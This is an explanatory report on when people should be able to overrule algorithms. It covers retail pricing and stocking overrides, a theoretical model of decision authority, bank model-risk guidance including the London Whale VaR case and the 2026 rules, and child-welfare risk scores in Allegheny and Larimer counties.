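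Almost four-fifths of the overrides the filter allows still lose money, but it works because a good override gains much more than a bad one loses. With these figures, a filter beats blocking every override as long as it is more than one and a half times as likely to allow a good one as a bad one. If it stopped half the good overrides instead of a fifth, the gain would disappear.

A serious objection to Zalando's version of this rule is that it relies on the forecast the manager may be disputing. Suppose a category manager learns that a style of jacket has suddenly gone out of fashion. The model still predicts healthy sales at a small discount, so by its forecast a deep discount would only reduce margin. The filter blocks the override even though the manager is right. The worse the model's mistake, the more likely the filter is to block a correct override. The experiments support the ranking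 on average, but they ran for two ordinary fortnights and provide little evidence about how it performs when the market changes suddenly.

The objection also affects how to interpret the profitable overrides. Huelden and colleagues suggest that in these cases managers went beyond the guardrails and the forecast supported them. If so, the forecast already favoured a lower price, and the manager mainly supplied the confidence to charge it. Zalando might have captured some of the gain by loosening the guardrails. But that would be risky without a second opinion, because the guardrails are meant to protect against forecasts that happen to favour drastic changes.

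A firm can reduce the problem by allowing a small random sample of the overrides that its filter would normally block. The results would show whether the filter still worked and help the firm build a better one. The firm could also use information that does not depend on the disputed forecast. At the car-parts retailer, product age separated good overrides from bad ones, so the retailer could have let merchants keep their veto only over new parts.

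Blocking overrides may also limit what the algorithm learns, because overrides produce sales data at prices it would not have chosen. An analysis summarised in 2026 by Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, found that early interventions are valuable mainly because they improve what a pricing algorithm learns, while later ones help most when they correct its errors. Judging a filter only on immediate profit would miss the benefit to learning.

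Firms can also help managers make better overrides. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's advice a constant weight, so they followed it too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they did not. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced this mistake. For example, a category manager who knows that the forecast already includes last week's sales has less reason to cut a price because last week was slow.

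### Overrides that serve someone else

Managers may also make bad overrides because of pressure from people whose interests differ from the firm's. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole describe a case they studied at a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts to its own stores and independent ones. An average store has room for about 25,000 of them, and a model recommends which to stock.

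In the product category studied, managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions. Roughly four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation they could possibly have improved. They did better where the model had little historical data or demand was volatile.

Independent owners worried about tying up cash in stock and saw the model as a way to sell them more parts. Managers overrode it no more often for these stores, but 37% of those overrides reduced the recommended stock, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. The independent stores often went without parts that would probably have sold.

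Nobody randomised which stores were independent, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the change in direction matches what the owners wanted, and neither ignorance nor distrust of algorithms easily explains why the same managers would be more cautious with one group of stores. Better forecasts would not remove the pressure. The paper suggests changing the incentives, for instance by letting independent stores stock parts on consignment, so that the owner pays only after a part sells.

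How the managers' work was organised also mattered. Analysts who specialised in choosing products for stores made worse decisions than generalists, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary by the accounting bodies that published the research. The value of an analyst's intervention depended greatly on gathering varied information that the model could not capture. A firm that limits analysts to checking recommendations may cut them off from the information that makes their checks useful.

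### Who should have the final decision?

Zalando's category managers did not know that their overrides were being blocked. They would soon notice a permanent filter, and might stop looking for trends if their conclusions seldom affected a price. Such reactions can take more than two weeks to appear. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports a field experiment at a pharmacy chain in which store managers who received authority over prices began using it only after two months.

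*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this problem. A firm must choose a project without knowing which one is good. Its AI identifies the best project for the firm with probability E, at no extra cost. A manager can also investigate, and succeeds with probability e, which rises with effort. The manager prefers a different project, which is worth less to the firm than the AI's choice.

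The firm first gives the decision right to either the manager or the AI. The manager then decides how hard to work. If whoever holds the decision right finds nothing, the other's recommendation takes effect. If neither finds anything, the firm does nothing.

Let B be the value to the firm of the AI's choice and αB the value of the manager's, where α is at most 1. The firm's expected payoff is

- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the manager has the decision right;
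- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI has it.

A better AI would always help if the manager's effort were fixed, but the manager works less as E rises. When the AI has the right to decide, the manager's work matters only if the AI fails. When the manager has that right, effort still falls because the AI's suggestion is an acceptable fallback, but it falls by less.

Suppose the AI's choice is worth 100 to the firm and the manager's is worth 90, and the manager gets half as much personal benefit from the AI's choice as from their own. Without an AI, the manager would succeed 80% of the time. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the manager's chance of success is 0.8(1 − E) when the AI decides and 0.8(1 − E/2) when the manager decides.

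| AI's chance of success | Manager's chance if the AI decides | Firm's payoff | Manager's chance if the manager decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 72.0 | 80% | 72.0 |
| 30% | 56% | 65.3 | 68% | 70.8 |
| 50% | 40% | 68.0 | 60% | 74.0 |
| 70% | 24% | 76.5 | 52% | 80.4 |
| 90% | 8% | 90.7 | 44% | 90.0 |

An AI that succeeds 30% of the time leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, whoever makes the final decision. At 70%, the AI succeeds more often than the manager, but the firm still does better if the manager has the final decision. At 90%, the manager's effort matters too little to justify this, and the firm should let the AI decide. By then the manager makes almost no effort, which would be dangerous if the AI later became less reliable and nobody noticed.

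Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI that a firm might want. Replacement AI is good enough to be given the right to decide and eventually to replace the person. Augmentation AI advises a manager who keeps the right to decide and whose effort does not fall much. Unreliable AI has the right to decide, but the firm deliberately keeps it less accurate than it could be so that people continue to pay attention. Antagonistic AI leaves the decision with the manager but makes suggestions the manager dislikes, to encourage a search for something better.

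Antagonistic AI could easily backfire. In an interview with Miller (2020), Athey gives the example of a hiring manager who prefers applicants similar to themselves. An unbiased AI might motivate this manager to read every application, but only to make a better case for the person they already wanted. Letting the AI overrule the manager would prevent this, but the manager would lose motivation.

The model is theoretical, and none of the override experiments measured effort. It also assumes that everyone knows how good the AI is and that a successful search reveals the right answer with certainty. It is useful because it identifies a drawback that a short trial cannot detect if managers are unaware of the filter. A firm considering a permanent filter should track whether the quality of proposed overrides declines after managers learn about it.

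*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that participants in a laboratory market were more willing to use a pricing algorithm when they could override it, as in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. However, adoption declined with experience whether or not participants could override the algorithm.

### What experts in 1998 expected by 2020

John Little argued in 1970 for models that managers could control, but he later expected many of their decisions to be automated. In *From Decision Support to Decision Automation*, Bucklin, Lehmann and Little (1998) predicted how much of marketing decision-making would be automated by 2020. They based the forecast on how new the product was and how stable its market was.

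| Product | Stable market | Market with a clear trend | Turbulent market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Full automation | Substantial | Partial |
| Extension of an existing product | Substantial | Partial | Limited |
| Innovation | Partial | Limited | Little |

They gave three reasons for expecting more automation. First, there were too many decisions for people to make well. Managers at Ocean Spray, a cranberry company, were responsible for 15,914 items in 429 areas. Second, models would make better decisions than managers with the same information. Third, firms would want to tailor prices and offers to individual shops and customers, which would multiply the number of decisions further. The main limitation of models was a lack of historical data, so people would keep more of the work where products or markets were new. The three authors also expected people to keep creating advertisements,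 which software can now do too.

The first car-parts trial fits the table well, since merchants beat the tool only on new parts. The later trial fits less well, because merchants' forecasts also raised profit on established high-margin parts. Bucklin and colleagues had allowed for this in principle, recommending that managers and models be combined wherever managers had information the models lacked. They also recommended adding that information to the model once someone could record it. A retailer following this advice would try to collect what its suppliers tell its merchants.

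Fashion was more automated than the table implies. Managers overrode only about 7% of Zalando's daily prices, even though tastes change quickly and most products are new each season, which should have meant limited automation at best. Bucklin and colleagues compared the future marketing manager to the pilot of a Boeing 777, who makes minor course corrections and is ready to take over in turbulence. Zalando's category managers come fairly close to this, although their corrections affect some of its biggest sellers. The car-parts merchants still made many of the decisions themselves, vetoing more than half of the tool's removals.

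## Banks: governing models instead of single decisions

A large bank cannot check each result its models produce. It may run hundreds of models, which score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments and estimate how much its traders could lose, and many of them run all day. US regulators therefore focused on the models themselves. They asked banks to control who builds and tests a model, who approves its use and who checks that it still works. Banks call these procedures model risk management.

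JPMorgan Chase had such procedures in 2012, when it lost at least $6.2 billion on trades whose risk it had measured with a newly approved model. In April 2026 the regulators replaced their guidance with a looser version that leaves out generative AI.

### What regulators asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The regulators defined a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into numerical estimates. The inputs could be people's judgements as long as the output was a number, so Little's advertising program would have qualified. A bank could suffer because a model was wrong or because someone used a sound model for the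 wrong purpose.

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which credit-card applicants will default. Under SR 11-7, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The bank enters the model in a central inventory, with its purpose, its limitations and the state of its testing. The inventory also covers models still in development and those recently retired.
2. The developers document their data, method and assumptions, and test how the model behaves with unusual inputs.
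3. People who neither built the model nor will use it validate it. They examine its logic, check that the program does what the documents describe, and compare its predictions with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 past customers an average default risk of 3%, about 300 of them should have defaulted.
4. The bank approves the model for stated uses. Approval for credit cards does not extend to mortgages.
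5. Once the model is in use, the bank keeps comparing predictions with outcomes, and at least once a year reviews whether the validation still holds.
6. Internal auditors check that everyone has followed the procedure, and the board of directors answers for the whole arrangement.

The regulators' guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. Reviewers must be able to follow the mathematics and read the code, have an incentive to object, and have enough standing that senior traders can't ignore their objections. The regulators also warned against relying on a model's users for this review. Users mostly notice the faults that hurt their own measured results.

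### Overrides as evidence

SR 11-7 treated overrides as a sign that a model probably had some limitation. The regulators asked banks to record why users ignored or changed a model's output, and to track how those overrides turned out. If overrides were frequent, or regularly improved on the model, the model probably needed rebuilding.

Tracking the results of overrides is good advice, but their frequency alone is a poor measure of whether a model is wrong. Zara's managers often overrode their pricing system, and attachment to an old rule explains much of the pattern better than any fault in the model. A bank that rebuilt a model whenever its staff disagreed with it might end up fitting the model to their habits.

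Overrides are harder to evaluate in lending than in retail because a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose the model recommends refusing 200 applicants, predicting that 9% of them would default, and loan officers approve them anyway. If 12 default instead of the expected 18, the officers may have known something useful. But if the officers refuse 200 applicants whom the model would have accepted, the bank can't tell whether those refusals were justified unless it lends to a random sample of the refused applicants, and few banks would want to explain the resulting losses.

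### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, partly in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In the first three months of 2012, its London traders tripled the net size of the derivatives portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market called him the London Whale. In 2013, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and a task force of JPMorgan managers each published a detailed account of what followed.

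JPMorgan limited the office's risk using a 95% daily value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. The office's VaR limit was $95 million. In mid-January its VaR went over that limit and took the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million.

The office was already preparing a new VaR model. Its staff thought the old one overstated the risk, and a lower figure would also help reduce the capital that regulators required against the portfolio. On 30 January, almost ten months after regulators issued SR 11-7, the bank approved the new model. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not cut their positions.

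| Decision | Who made it | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a new VaR model | A senior trader in the office, who gave the job to a mathematician reporting to him | The mathematician had never built a VaR model and had little support |
| Raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of January | Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer | The request cited the new model, which the bank had not yet approved |
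| Approve the new model | The bank's Model Review Group | The group required little testing against past results and relied on tests that the office supplied |
| Run the model on spreadsheets | The office, with the group's knowledge | Staff copied data between files by hand, and the office never completed the automation it had promised |

The task force later found errors in the spreadsheets. In one step, the model was supposed to measure how much a rate had changed by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates:

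(new − old) / ((new + old)/2)

The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

(new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the first formula gives 9.5% and the second 4.8%. The mistake halves every calculated change, so the market looks half as volatile as it is. The task force concluded that this had probably lowered the VaR, but could not tell by how much, partly because it was unclear whether the error affected every position. The new model was meant to produce a lower figure anyway, so the error may account for only part of the fall.

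### Why independent validation failed

Independent validation should have caught this error. JPMorgan's Model Review Group was separate from the office and had to approve the model before anyone used it, and its members were qualified to find a wrong denominator. But they concentrated on the method, spent too little time on the spreadsheets that implemented it, and accepted a promise to fix known problems instead of requiring the fixes first.

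The timing made a thorough review harder. The office was over its limit, the temporary increase was due to expire on 31 January, and its staff were pressing for a decision. Any delay would have left senior people with an open breach. Under SR 11-7's test, the group was competent and formally independent but seems to have lacked the standing, or the will, to make the office wait.

A limit works only if the people it restrains cannot redefine the measurement. The office could have met its VaR limit by selling positions, but instead it helped replace the model used to calculate VaR. A bank can have good reasons to change a risk model, but the middle of a breach is a bad time to do it. As a precaution, the bank could have run both models side by side for several months, kept the old limit in force on the old model, and required someone outside the office to explain the difference. A new model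 needs especially thorough explanation if it halves the measured risk of an unchanged portfolio.

There were other warnings. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the actual loss. The office's chief market risk officer dismissed that result as "garbage", so the model the office challenged vigorously was the one that produced an unwelcome estimate. The OCC received routine notices of limit breaches and of the new VaR model but did not pursue them at the time.

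A correct VaR figure might not have prevented the loss. VaR is based on past price movements, and much of the danger came from the size of the positions, which the traders could not sell without moving prices against themselves. Managers had also shown that they would raise a limit when the office reached it. But if the figure had stayed well above the limit through February and March, they would at least have had to keep making that decision while the portfolio was growing.

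On 10 May, JPMorgan disclosed losses of about $2 billion, went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In September 2013 it agreed to pay American and British regulators about $920 million in penalties.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the main elements of the old one, including inventories, validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but is less demanding.

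| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that use theory to turn data into estimates | Complex methods of this kind; simple arithmetic and purely rule-based software are excluded |
| Reviewing validation | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use require |
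| Overrides | Record the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

A smaller bank may still need the guidance if it relies heavily on complex models or does unusual business. The agencies also want a bank's effort to match what is at stake. They judge how material a model is by its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A bank may need to do little more with an immaterial model than list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

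JPMorgan's case helps in assessing some of the new wording. The agencies exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and one of the bank's errors was a wrong division in a spreadsheet. That division would still be covered because it was part of a statistical model, but a bank that sorted its spreadsheets carelessly could miss the connection. The agencies also accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, provided the bank tells those affected and adds controls such as limits on the model's use. That is reasonable for a bank facing a sudden change in the market, but at JPMorgan the urgency came from the breach.

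The guidance's most disputed sentence states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that regulators may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of models. An examiner therefore cannot object to a missing model inventory alone, and has to connect it to a broken law or a danger to the bank. In January 2012, an examiner could fairly easily have shown that the weak review of JPMorgan's VaR model departed from guidance, but showing that it was unsafe would have been much easier in May, after the losses.

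The change is smaller in legal terms than it looks, because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 confirming that guidance does not bind banks. In practice, though, banks had treated SR 11-7 as close to compulsory. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, even concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act.

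### The regulators' reasons and the gap they left

The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) linked the change to its wider effort to reduce "unnecessary burden" and to base examinations on risk. It had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year. In April, besides replacing the 2011 document, it withdrew its handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had discussed overrides of applicants' scores (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

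The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to rely on their own risk management for anything it does not cover, and planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

There is a sound argument for the exclusion. The 2011 procedures suit a model that gives the same answer to the same input and changes only when the bank changes it. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may update it without the bank's involvement, so a validation report from March could describe a system that is no longer in use in June. The American Banker commentary argues that strict application of SR 11-7 had been slowing careful uses of language models. It supports removing the old framework, but not without a replacement.

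The exclusion also creates an odd incentive. SR 26-2 still covers a conventional statistical model that scores loan applicants. If the bank replaces that model with a language model that reads the application and recommends a decision, the guidance no longer applies, even though the new system is harder to test and the applicant has as much to lose. The bank must still obey lending law and avoid unsafe practices, but it has less guidance on what counts as adequate testing.

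Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must deal with these risks even if regulators find the technology too fast-moving for definitive guidance. By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Examiners asked how banks limited their systems' behaviour, organised human review and could shut a system down in an emergency, but they did not demand particular practices. In September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

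### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that covers the AI banks already use. A recent executive order had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for artificial intelligence. The OCC defines it as the technologies formerly covered by the term "artificial intelligence", along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The agency prepared the document with AI's help, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

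The framework guides examiners and sets no enforceable standards for banks. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers the rest. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system makes a bad loan more likely, for example, the bank should manage that as credit risk. The framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC expects to revise it regularly.

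Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This corrects a weakness in SR 26-2, which does not count purely rule-based software as a model, whatever the software is allowed to do.

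The framework includes a method for sorting systems into risk tiers, but the OCC calls it illustrative, and banks can use other categories. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors a bank might consider, including the effect on customers, whether an action can be reversed, how much the system does on its own, how sensitive its data are and what it has permission to do. An agent that sends large payments would rank high on most of these even if it rarely made a mistake. An agent that suggests customer replies for an employee to edit would usually rank much lower.

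The OCC lets a bank choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop for an AI system, based on the consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether mistakes can be undone. It does not specify a point at which a person must approve the system's decisions. A person on the loop, as the OCC defines the role, has both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene.

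Practical ability is the harder half of that definition to meet. If an agent makes 600 payments a minute and an employee needs two minutes to recognise a problem and stop it, 1,200 payments will have gone out by then. The employee has full authority to intervene, but to stop those payments the bank would need an automatic limit or a delay long enough for someone to act. Having people approve each action requires many staff. If a system produces 10,000 alerts a day and each takes two minutes to review, the bank needs about 42 people working eight-hour days without a break, and some may review less carefully than others.

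The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on how important the system is, and the most consequential uses may call for more independent validation. For more autonomous systems, a bank might rehearse how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it. The OCC wants monitoring to cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

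Rare failures take many tests to find. If an agent mishandles a certain kind of request in 2% of attempts, a single test will miss the problem 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 149 attempts, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. If the supplier then updates the model, those attempts are no longer good evidence. This is a practical reason to adapt validation to systems that change continually, as the OCC suggests, but also to do more of it.

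### The state examiners' guide

The OCC's framework covers only the banks it supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). When that article appeared on 16 September, the agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, had just published a guide with questions examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and tiers for sorting uses by risk.

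The state guide matters because most US banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so SR 26-2 is not primarily meant for them. Small banks are less likely to have specialists who can test a language model, and more likely to buy a finished product. For purchased models, SR 26-2 recommends that banks learn how the product works and monitor its results, even when the supplier keeps the code secret. An examiner's list of questions may give some small banks their first reason to ask their suppliers the same questions.

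### What each kind of review can find

Governing the model works best against errors that are small in each case but large in total. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, and the true rate is 3%. A loan officer who handles 500 of them would expect 10 defaults and see about 15. Even if the model were right, an officer would see 15 or more about 8% of the time, so this looks like an unlucky year. The bank as a whole has 50,000 such loans and would see about 1,500 defaults instead of 1,000, which chance cannot plausibly explain. A reviewer reading one file at a time would not find this error, and could also miss that a model refuses one group of applicants too often, since each refusal may look defensible by itself.

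Central oversight can also find a failure that several models share. If a bank's models for cards, car loans and mortgages all use the same faulty income data, each product's reviewers may blame the errors on conditions specific to that product. For this reason, SR 26-2 asks banks to look at risk across models. An inventory that records where each model gets its data lets reviewers see the common source.

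People who read individual cases find errors that don't show up in averages. A credit model can pass every validation test and still refuse an applicant because the file contains another person's debt. The applicant can point this out at once, and some laws require a person to be available to hear the objection. At JPMorgan, anyone who looked at the portfolio could have asked why it had tripled in three months, regardless of which VaR model was correct. Traders at other firms noticed the positions because they moved prices, and newspapers were writing about them by early April, a month before the bank admitted a serious problem.

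Outside the US, officials from the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board now consider checks of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process. Validating the model may not be enough either. At Bank of England meetings quoted in Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), participants doubted that traditional validation would be sustainable as AI agents spread, and firms preferred testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

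How a bank selects cases for human review matters at least as much as how many it selects. In a response to the Financial Stability Board, Shankar objected to examples in which staff step in when the AI's own confidence score is low. Supervision then depends on a score produced by the system being supervised, and mistakes with high confidence scores do not trigger a review.

Suppose a bank's AI system answers 10,000 customer queries and gets 300 wrong. It marks 500 answers as uncertain, and 180 of these are wrong. If staff check only the uncertain answers, they correct 180 errors, which is an efficient use of their time, but the other 120 reach customers and the bank doesn't know how many it missed. If staff also check 500 of the 9,500 confident answers at random, they should find about six errors. That corrects very little, but it lets the bank estimate that a little over 1% of the confident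 answers are wrong, and notice if the figure rises after the supplier's next update.

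## Child-welfare calls and bail: officials who may overrule a risk score

When governments use a model to help decide whether to investigate a family or jail a defendant, an official usually makes the decision, with the risk score as one piece of evidence, and may overrule the score. Researchers have studied this arrangement closely among child-welfare workers who screen reports of neglect and judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail. The workers often overruled scores that were wrong, but most of the judges would have made better decisions by following the scores.

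### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible child neglect, such as inadequate housing or poor hygiene, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The county investigates physical and sexual abuse separately, without the tool, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*.

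Screeners make more than 80 of these decisions a day, and the county may hold hundreds of facts about a family. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that before the tool arrived, screeners screened in almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The tool works as follows:

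1. The screener records the allegation, lists the people in the household and checks their names against the county's database.
2. The tool collects those people's records, including earlier child-welfare reports, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.
3. For each child, it estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.
4. It converts the estimates into a score from 1 to 20 for the whole report.

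The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, using 800 pieces of information about each. That version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

At first, a removal score of 18 or more made a report a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could still approve screening it out. Under the current rules, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number if the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, and a "low-risk protocol" label if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. The software preselects the matching decision, and supervisors regularly change it. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff accepted the automatic screen-in for only 61% of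 the reports that received one, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence what they conclude after visiting the family.

### A fault that tested the screeners

After the launch, the county discovered that some scores were wrong. When the software looked up a family's records during a call, some queries returned zero by mistake, so a parent with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as an accidental experiment. They recalculated the score each screener should have seen and compared it with the one displayed. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

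| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All that the tool labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the difference between correct and mistaken labels must be more than nine points. Screeners took some account of the tool. Once it was in use, they screened in 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58% before, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%.

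The screeners corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they treated reports with inflated scores much like reports with correct ones. This may be the safer error if the main concern is missing an endangered child, but some families probably received an unnecessary visit because of a software fault.

Besides the score, screeners had the caller's account, and they could open the family's records themselves, where the correct history was still visible. They had also done the job without a score and knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, but they lack the data to answer this. They also note that the tool displayed no reasons for its scores. A list of inputs might have helped screeners spot the fault, or it might have led them to think they no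 longer needed to open the records.

The experiment shows that screeners could get facts that the model should have used from another source. It does not show that they could have improved on a correct score, because the researchers judged them mainly by their agreement with it. The screeners also seem not to have realised that the system had a fault, even while they were compensating for it. Someone had to compare inputs across many reports to find the fault, as a bank's model validators would.

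### Race and the dispute over the tool

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the study found that the tool's decisions would have been racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding mistakes.

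Critics doubt that this protection is enough. The American Civil Liberties Union concluded in 2023 that the tool led to higher screen-in rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents, according to the AI Incident Database's *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*. An Associated Press review in 2022 raised concerns about the reliability of such tools and their potential to harden racial disparities. Part of the concern is that a family that relies on public services leaves more records than one that pays for private help. The model also predicts removal, which officials decide, so its scores can reflect their biases as well as real dangers.

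The county's director of human services, Erin Dalton, replies that screeners would otherwise have to make thousands of decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The department also cites Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023), who compared Black–white gaps before and after the tool's launch and used reports it did not cover as a benchmark. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap in screen-in rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The gap in removal rates among investigated children fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

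These reductions are large, but they do not come from a randomised trial, and the county changed other policies during the same period. The department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that after a new version of the tool came into use, the share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services fell by eight percentage points. But the share also fell for children in abuse cases, which the tool does not score, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

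The developers have partly answered the worry that the tool predicts only what officials do. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan and Benavides Prado linked the scores to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital and found that children the tool identified as at risk were considerably more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. The scores therefore reflect real danger to some extent, but could still overstate it for some groups.

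Cheng's result and the county's are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who didn't. If both results are right, screeners using the tool treat Black and white families more equally than either the screeners or the tool would alone.

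That depends on screeners being willing to disagree with the tool. In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022), which the department summarises, some felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Screeners did not know which data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly different information to work out what affected the score.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

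Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool, developed by the same research group, in Larimer County, Colorado. It also predicted removal within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. A score of 1 meant a probability below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model used family history but not the new allegation, and workers could already look up nearly everything it used.

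Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and chose to investigate about 30% of them. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to two groups. Teams could see the scores for only one group, and a family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Teams didn't have to consult the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

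To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after a child entered the trial.

| Outcome | Effect of making the score available | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Combined index of six kinds of hospital visit | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% of the index | −60% | 0.004 |

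Injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The tool probably prevented injuries, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. All six fell, which is encouraging, though one visit could count as more than one kind. The researchers found no clear effect on new reports or removals.

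The workers did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, with or without the tool. The total number of investigations did not change either, but the workers got better at choosing which children to investigate. Children they decided not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards than similar children in the control group. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children the workers chose to investigate, compared with 6% in the control group.

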